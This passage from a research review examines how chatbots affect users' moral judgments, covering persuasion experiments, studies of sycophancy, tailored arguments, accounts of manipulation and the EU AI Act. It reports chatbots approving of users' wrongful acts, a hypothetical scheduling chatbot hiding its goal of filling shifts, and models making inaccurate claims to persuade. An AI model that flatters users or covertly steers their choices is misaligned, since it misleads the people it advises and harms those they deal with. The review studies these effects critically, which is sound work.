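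The size of the problem depends on how closely a person's two ratings of the same act correlate. If that correlation is *r*, regression alone predicts

second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average).

The participants' average first rating was about 6. If the correlation between first and later ratings is *r* = 0.5, the formula predicts that acts first rated 7.48 would fall to 6.74 and acts first rated 3.19 would rise to 4.60. The actual ratings after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67. With *r* = 0.8, the formula predicts 7.18 and 3.75, and persuasion would have to explain the rest of the change. A correlation of 0.5 may be too low for ratings only two weeks apart, but the calculation shows that the averages in the table can't establish whether persuasion changed the ratings.

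Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral rounds into acts that people first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Right after the chats, ratings had moved significantly in both directions, but only in the rounds with persuasion. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect. Five minutes of thinking about the act might still explain it, since nobody discussed the acts with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them.

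Their case for a lasting effect is much weaker. They compared the ratings right after the chat with those two weeks later. In the neutral rounds, high ratings had fallen significantly, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady. They conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same result could occur without any lasting effect. If both sets of ratings started at 7.5, the chatbot could have lowered one set to 7.0, where it stayed, while the other drifted down to 7.0 on its own over the two weeks. Ruling this out requires comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets.

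The researchers' overall persuasion index has a similar flaw. In the persuasion rounds, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, so regression to the mean from both ends adds up. In the neutral rounds, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the regression cancels out.

Participants also rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because people can like an adviser and still see which way the adviser is pushing them, and a test with 53 people could easily miss a modest difference in ratings. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their view, and in which direction, would have been more informative.

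### When the advisor reverses its advice

Outside an experiment, people who hear a chatbot's view may soon hear the opposite view from a friend. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested opposing advice on 62 US military cadets. Over three months of simulated command exercises, 41 cadets had a humanoid robot as their advisor and 21 had a human.

The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians while about six million soldiers died to saving all the soldiers while about four million civilians died. After the cadets first chose, their advisor recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally effective, at 49% and 48%.

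The same advisor then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. But the cadets changed back only after new advice, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot's influence fades by itself. They may have returned to their own values or just followed the latest recommendation. Of the 20 cadets whose final choice differed from their first, 19 had become more protective of civilians, which suggests that the second recommendation had some effect of its own. Giving half the cadets the two recommendations in the opposite order would have helped distinguish these explanations.

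### Do people discount moral advice from AI?

One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," which is a common attitude. In four studies with more than 2,600 people, summarised in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than humans who gave the same advice. People also had less trust in advisors who made utilitarian judgments. Even so, Lyu and colleagues' consequence-based chatbot changed people's scores about as much as their duty-based one.

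In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 153 people read short justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written either by people or by models from the GPT-3.5 family. The readers guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other. In general, they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. But in emotionally difficult dilemmas like the bridge dilemma, they agreed more with the AI's justifications than with the human ones.

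That study can't show that believing an AI wrote an argument caused readers to disagree with it. Readers formed that belief themselves, and disliking an argument may lead someone to decide that a machine wrote it.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) controlled what people knew about the source of the advice. They randomly divided 642 people into three groups and gave them dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. In the group that saw no advice, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over an AI. Among people who read both the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, the human's share was 53.2% when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they weren't, so labelling reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The larger drop from 72.6% is harder to interpret, because the first group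 said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful.

Distrusting a chatbot may not stop people from following its moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas much like the Saturday promise. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the source had no significant effect on their judgments.

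In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about other problems. The chatbot gave half of them absurd answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to a student whose teammates weren't doing their share. This half trusted the chatbot much less than the others did, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced both groups about equally.

In the third study, all 663 participants received advice to make the selfish choice, such as selling the laptop online, but the reasons varied. The advice came with sensible reasons, with only a restatement of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. On a 100-point scale, the advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. Adding sensible reasons did not change this effect significantly, while absurd reasons moved people about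 7 points the other way.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. But the version without reasons may not have been entirely neutral, since it reminded readers of the higher price. The effects were also modest, and the researchers measured them only right after the advice. If the conclusion is right, a chatbot that just told the user to take the Saturday shift might sway them as much as one that explained why.

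Participants' own reports did not match how much their answers changed. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers shifted no more than those of people who read no reasons.

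## What does a chatbot's agreement do to the user?

Chatbots often agree with users without any instruction to persuade them. In experiments, people whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel felt more in the right and less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot criticised them. It is much less clear whether an agreeable chatbot affects people's judgment more than a neutral chatbot or no chatbot does.

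### How often do chatbots approve?

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which the journal *Science* published in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The 11,587 test messages included 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 AITA posts whose authors the forum had blamed. The other 6,560 described potentially harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work. The score was

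approval rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies),

which leaves out replies that took no clear side.

On average, the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than people's. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models approved of 51% of the AITA posters and 47% of the harmful acts. The human rate for the AITA posts was 0% only because the researchers had picked posts that the forum condemned.

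Most replies to the advice requests didn't count towards the score because they didn't take a clear side. The typical model took one in only 885 replies, so an approval rate of 87% means it openly approved in about a quarter of all its replies. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still approved much more often than people when the unclear replies were included.

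Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert advice may be a poor guide to how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. A user who asks a close friend about the Saturday shift may well hear "take it". In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers say the right comparison depends on whether people treat the chatbot as an adviser, an editor or something else. They chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral. They got similar results with paid crowd workers, but say it is an open question how close friends would compare.

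Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure, but it doesn't affect the experiments on users, which compare one kind of reply with another.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (The preprint reports only two, with 1,604 people.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four AITA quarrels. In all four, the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved of the poster's conduct or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

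In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o. To take part, recruits had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four types, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. About half of the 1,713 recruits could not remember one.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a critical one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

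| Measure | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

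In people's own quarrels, those who used the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who used the critical one, were 10% less willing to make amends and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences in scores are 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for making amends. The 10% drop implies average scores for making amends of roughly 4.9 with the critical chatbot and 4.4 with the approving one, so the average person still leaned slightly towards making amends after eight rounds of approval.

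A warm tone had no significant effect on either judgment, so making chatbots colder is unlikely to solve the problem. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. The preprint found that people described the approving chatbot as objective about as often as they did the critical one.

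### Is agreement the cause, or criticism?

According to the preprint, one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, and it measured people's views only after the chat, so it can't show how much of the one-point gap came from approval. Approval might have raised people's ratings of being in the right from 4.7 to 5.2 while criticism lowered them from 4.7 to 4.2, or approval might have had no effect while criticism lowered them from 5.2 to 4.2.

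Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implied approval. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that a neutral chatbot might have had much the same effect as the approving one.

Some of the same researchers later made a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove affirming language from its replies. In an extra experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed conflicts. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't refute the *Science* result, but it suggests that much of the gap in that study could come from the effect of the critical chatbot.

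Nobody knew who was at fault in the real quarrels, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Each chatbot's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything, so if a user had in fact behaved well, the critical chatbot was the one that misled them. The claim that approval distorts judgment is better supported in the imagined quarrels, where the forum's top-voted comment had blamed the poster, although such a comment is an imperfect standard.

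### From saying to doing

The score for making amends combines three statements, such as "I should apologize for what happened". People can agree that they should apologise and never do it. The experiments came closest to measuring behaviour when they had participants write a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The difference is large, but nobody received the messages, and participants had nothing to lose by apologising on someone else's behalf.

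In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied choices that mostly involved real money. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, some of which were moral. In one moral task, the participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent is doubled, but it has a 10% chance of being lost. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they either chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or didn't chat.

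The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the chats should have widened the gap between people leaning towards a high amount and people leaning towards a low one. Instead, the high group came down by 0.113 standard deviations and the low group went up by 0.103, so the change in the gap was

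−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was hardly different from the gap with no chat. The extra agreement cancelled the moderating effect but didn't make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from opposing points.

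The effect was about the same in moral tasks as in others, but none of the moral tasks resembled a quarrel. A person deciding how to split $3 with a stranger has no grievance and little to be ashamed of. Someone who has just let a friend down has more reason to want approval, and may discount the chatbot's approval less.

### Do people become more certain or more extreme?

People are often strongly attached to their side in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. The changes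 in attitude came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore make people more extreme through its choice of facts, even if it never complimented them.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in those experiments did not change attitudes. The shifts came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

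Other studies suggest that disagreement lowers certainty more than agreement raises it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one put accuracy before agreement. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. But people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

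A user can feel more certain after a chat without becoming more extreme. After talking to the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people chose less extreme options but were more confident that they had chosen well.

### Does approval pay?

In the *Science* experiments, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. They rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive. If companies train models on users' ratings and profit when users come back, they have little reason to reduce sycophancy and may increase it. The researchers therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem and propose that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release.

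The comparison partly explains the preference, because few people would enjoy eight rounds with a chatbot that treats them as morally unacceptable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a fairer test, in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them to continue with, against 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

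People can prefer some agreement without wanting ever more of it. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the sycophantic versions no better than the default, but they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, all of which favoured the user's leaning, with no upward trend since 2024. The incentive seems more likely to keep sycophancy near its present level than to drive it steadily upward. That would still be a problem if the present level is too high for moral advice.

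### From one conversation to a habit

The influence of a single chat might matter little if friends correct it, or a lot if it recurs every week. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports the longest experiment covered here, in which 1,364 people either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks or had no chatbot. The topics included actions such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, on which a chatbot could easily give bad advice.

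People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot and became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, scored no lower on intellectual humility, and were no more certain of their views. Their certainty also didn't grow over the three weeks. The study therefore gives no sign that repeated approval makes people steadily more self-righteous, though it didn't follow actual quarrels to see who apologised.

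Some effects of regular use may have little to do with what information the chatbot has about the user. In *Tailored to you*, a September 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had summaries of their earlier chats, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

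People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. People also found the chatbot more useful and competent over time, and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it knew anything about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated use. This is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of chatting from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

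Personalisation made some difference, but not always in the expected direction. After the first session, both personalised groups (memory and survey) were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The memory version had nothing stored yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. By the end of the week, the memory group and the group without personalisation had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such drop for friends or experts, although only the difference for experts was statistically significant.

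The DeepMind study didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a user profile makes them agree more often when they shouldn't, at least on messages designed to invite such agreement. So a chatbot that remembers users' lives could still affect their moral judgment by agreeing with them more, even if its memory doesn't make them feel closer to it.

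## Does tailoring a moral argument to the listener work, and when is it manipulation?

A chatbot can use a user's values to argue against the user's moral judgment as well as to support it. Psychologists have found that an opposing view is often more persuasive when it appeals to the listener's values. In experiments with AI, using personal information has added little persuasive power, but most of those experiments used demographic facts such as age and political party instead of moral values.

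### One policy, two arguments

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested moral reframing in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). Earlier research had found that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write arguments to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to the other side's values.

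One test policy was higher military spending, which conservatives tend to favour. The argument from loyalty and authority was that a strong military unites the country and keeps it great. The argument from fairness was that the armed forces give disadvantaged people a reliable income and a chance to get ahead. Liberals supported higher spending more after reading the fairness argument. Similarly, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights.

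The two arguments may not support quite the same policy, though. Someone persuaded by the fairness argument has a reason to favor higher pay for recruits, but not more spending on missiles.

The technique is easy to turn into an instruction for a chatbot. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has one model try to persuade another, and suggests in the prompt that it work out the other's core values from the conversation and then explain how its own view fits them.

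### The Moral Debater

*The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automated moral framing before ChatGPT existed. The system extends Project Debater, IBM's software for arguing about controversial topics. The user enters a topic, a side and the moral foundations to target. The system searches 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic, and a classifier labels the foundations each sentence expresses. The system drops sentences that express no foundation or an unwanted one, then assembles the remaining claims and evidence for the chosen side into an argument. For example, it produced one argument against globalization about the loss of old traditions and another about harm to indigenous people.

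The researchers generated three versions of the argument for each side of ten topics. Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked the versions by how effective they seemed. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Foundations targeted | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| None in particular | 2.03 | 2.13 |

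Both groups preferred the care and fairness version, and the conservatives liked it even more than the liberals did. If moral reframing had worked as expected, the conservatives would have preferred the second version. Zangari and colleagues note that Western cultures often prioritize care and fairness, which might explain the shared preference.

A simpler explanation is that the system never produced a distinctly conservative argument. By the researchers' count, loyalty, authority and sanctity made up 66% of the moral content in arguments meant to target them and 68% in arguments with no target. The arguments aimed at conservatives also scored lower for quality than the care and fairness ones (3.8 vs. 4.2 out of 5). The study shows that a system can select arguments by moral content, but with only six readers and no measure of whether anyone changed their mind, it doesn't show that matching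 arguments to the listener works.

### Does it help to know who is listening?

Larger experiments have tested whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. In the best known, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms with either GPT-4 or another person, arguing for a side chosen at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

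When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons (1.812 / (1 + 1.812)).

That figure compares an AI that had personal information with humans who didn't. To isolate the effect of the information, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but they reported in their *Author Correction* (2026) that it was not. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the information may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

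Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policies. Some messages were tailored to as many as nine demographic and political facts about the reader, some were tailored to false information about them, and some were not tailored.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had 76,977 British adults talk with AI models about political issues. For some participants, the personal information included their initial opinion and their explanation of it.

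In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), Americans divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a post for each charity. People or GPT-4.5 had tailored some of the posts to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored posts raised more money than generic ones only in the second experiment, which is included in the table.

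| Experiment | Measure | Tailored | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Increase in odds of agreement, compared with a human opponent | 81.2% | 21.9% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Shift in opinion, out of 100 | 4.83 points | 6.20 points |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Shift in opinion, out of 100 | About 8.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Share of bonus donated per post | 13.7% | 11.1% |

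The 0.43-point gain in the large British study is statistically reliable but small, and no personalisation method Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point. The gain in the charity experiment combines posts by people and GPT-4.5, but readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

The studies' results differ less than they seem to, because the wide interval in the debate study includes small effects like those in the others. Tailoring may still have mattered more in the debate study, because GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences per turn and had to choose its arguments carefully. In the British study, the AI could make many points in one conversation, and at least one of them would probably appeal to almost anyone.

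Tailoring a message to wrong information about the listener seems to reduce its persuasiveness more reliably than accurate tailoring increases it. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to false information about people moved them 3.12 points, about half as far as generic messages did. In the second charity experiment, GPT-4.5's mismatched posts scored 4.55 for persuasiveness. A chatbot might therefore be more persuasive if it ignores an outdated profile of the user.

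### Tailoring to values

You can tell little about a person's moral values from their age and party. Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz made a similar objection to the 2024 study, arguing that messages should be tailored to psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain them. This is a good defence of the study as a test of political advertising, but a chatbot with months of personal conversations may know much more about a person than a campaign does. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' physiology without telling them, cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones, but finds the overall evidence on tailoring mixed.

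The British study also tested moral reframing. AI models told to connect their position to the listener's core moral values were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Human persuaders may not gain much from appealing to values either. Those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included champion debaters. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders chose their own strategies, so other differences may have affected the result.

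None of these experiments is a clean test of moral reframing by AI. In the British study, the instruction to appeal to values probably left less room for facts, and the model may have appealed to values the listener didn't hold. A better experiment would first measure people's moral foundations, then randomly assign each person an argument that matches theirs or one that doesn't, with the same number of facts in both.

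Policy debates may also be a poor guide to personal dilemmas. A voter may learn something new about immigration from a chatbot, but a user deciding whether to help a friend on Saturday already knows most of the facts. They still have to decide how to weigh those facts, so an appeal to their values might make more difference.

A changed opinion also doesn't guarantee changed behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and actions were correlated. Changes in opinion can fade too. In the study with champion debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

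### What makes influence manipulative?

An argument can persuade a listener and still wrong them. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that people could see their system as an attempt at manipulation, and say that users should know how it uses information about their morals. Philosophers disagree about whether telling users this would be enough to avoid manipulation.

On one account, manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a version of this view in 2019, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Guilt trips are an obvious counterexample, because a friend who says "after everything I've done for you" may be manipulating the listener openly.

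On a second account, manipulation bypasses reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This definition covers the guilt trip, but it also makes many ordinary appeals to emotion suspect. Asking the user to picture the friend alone with a sofa and a van appeals to emotion, but it also reminds the user of something that matters.

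Michael Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulators are careless about reasons. They want their influence to work, but don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. On this view, someone who uses a true and relevant argument can still be manipulating, if they would have used a bad one just as readily. But this may also cover a barrister who is paid to win, whom few people would call a manipulator.

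The table applies these accounts to three chatbots that discuss the Saturday promise.

| Account | Argues openly from the user's values | Has a concealed goal | Flatters because training rewarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Only if it doesn't require intent |
| Bypasses reasoning | Usually not | Not necessarily | Partly |
| Careless about reasons | Only if any effective reason would do | Usually | Yes, if a system can be careless |

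#### The open argument

Suppose the first chatbot says, "You've told me loyalty matters to you, so here is how the promise looks from that point of view." The user can see that the argument is tailored and can reject it. John Rawls, the philosopher whose account of ethics influenced Delphi's designers, allowed people to argue from premises they don't accept themselves if they say so and are sincere.

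On Klenk's account, an open argument can still be manipulative. Suppose fairness is the better reason to keep the promise, because the friend helped with the user's own move, but the chatbot leaves it out and appeals to loyalty because that is more likely to persuade this user. The argument is open and gives the user something to think about, but the chatbot chose it for its persuasive effect.

#### The concealed goal

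The second chatbot belongs to the employer's scheduling app. It presents itself as a neutral adviser, but has instructions to fill shifts. It resembles the persuasive chatbot that Teng and colleagues used, whose instructions gave it a "neutral position" and told it not to reveal which way it was pushing. The employer's chatbot could still engage the user's reasoning, for instance by accurately describing the overtime pay and the user's overdue rent. The problem is that the user doesn't know why it mentions only those facts.

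Concealment may be especially effective when the adviser is a machine. Lyu and colleagues point out that people resist moral persuasion when they suspect a hidden agenda, but often assume that a chatbot has no motives of its own.

Disclosing the goal would end the secrecy but might not end the influence. In a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues, voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still changed some of their views. Users also can't be relied on to notice bad reasons. In the study with champion debaters, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). In the British study, 62% of the claims made by a version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A persuader that makes as many claims as possible,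 true or not, fits Klenk's description well.

#### The flattery nobody intended

The third chatbot tells the user to take the shift because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Nobody at the company wanted the user to let a friend down, and the chatbot had no instruction to flatter.

A chatbot's flattery is arguably manipulation even if nobody intended it, because a trait can have a purpose that nobody planned. Some orchids attract pollinating insects by looking like their mates, and biologists call this deception although the orchid has no intentions. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters people because flattery won their approval in training, the behaviour exists because of its effect on people. The user is also in much the same position as someone flattered deliberately. And if manipulation required intent, a company could avoid the accusation by never checking what its training had produced.

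On the other side, manipulation is usually something one person does to another, and a person can be blamed for it. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low may please its owner, but it isn't manipulating them. Training for approval rewards replies that people like, not changes in what they believe, so any effect on the user's moral judgment may be a side effect. The comparison with orchids also depends on the model having learned flattery because it worked, but the experiments on training stages suggest that small models learn much of it earlier, by imitating example dialogues.

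The objection about intent is strongest while the developer doesn't know about the flattery. Once the developer has measured it and kept it because users come back, the developer has chosen the influence for its effect, and the chatbot's case is much closer to the employer's. Until then, "defective" seems a better word than "manipulative", although the harm to the friend is the same.

### What the EU AI Act bans

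The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is prohibited only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
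3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The open argument from loyalty does not meet the first condition, even if it changes the user's mind. The employer's chatbot probably does, because it deceives the user about its purpose. It could also meet the next two if the user would have kept the promise after hearing neutral advice. But a missed house move is unlikely to count as significant harm. Using the same chatbot to persuade an exhausted lorry driver to take another night shift would be much more likely to break the law.

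Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban might apply if the employer's chatbot used a note about overdue rent to pressure the user, but it too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The word "purposefully" makes the flattering chatbot a difficult case. The second condition covers effects as well as aims, and under the Act's recitals a company need not have intended the harm, but the technique itself must still be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this broadly, accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts could interpret the requirement more narrowly. Even on the broad reading, someone would have to show that flattery impaired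 the user's decision and led to serious harm, for instance by encouraging them to stop taking essential medicine.

The ban also concerns decisions and behaviour, so a chatbot that changes what someone thinks is right falls outside it until that person acts. AI's effects on attitudes don't reliably predict its effects on actions, so most of the persuasion experiments would be weak evidence of a violation. Ordinary moral advice about friends, family and work will rarely meet all the ban's conditions, so developers' own rules will govern most of it.

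## Do chatbots make people's moral views more alike?

A handful of models now give moral advice to a very large number of people. If those models all lean the same way, moral views across a population could become more alike. This worry about homogenisation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Different models give similar moral answers. To test this, researchers have to put the same cases to several models and compare the verdicts.
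- Models base their answers on a narrower set of values than people do. This requires comparing the reasons that models and people give for the same cases.
- Users' own views converge. This requires measuring people's views before and after they use a chatbot and checking whether the spread has shrunk.

The evidence about models is much better than the evidence about users. Even if models express similar moral views, their users' views may not become more alike, because people may ignore a chatbot's advice, or the chatbot may adapt it to each of them.

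### Do different models give the same verdict?

The seven models that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested on AITA posts often disagreed about who was at fault. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and a negative score means systematic disagreement. Alpha ranged from −0.64 to 0.33 between pairs of models. When a model judged the same posts again, its agreement with itself ranged from 0.37 to 0.89, so randomness explains only part of the disagreement between models.

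Two small models produced the most extreme results. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79.2% of cases, and Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither.

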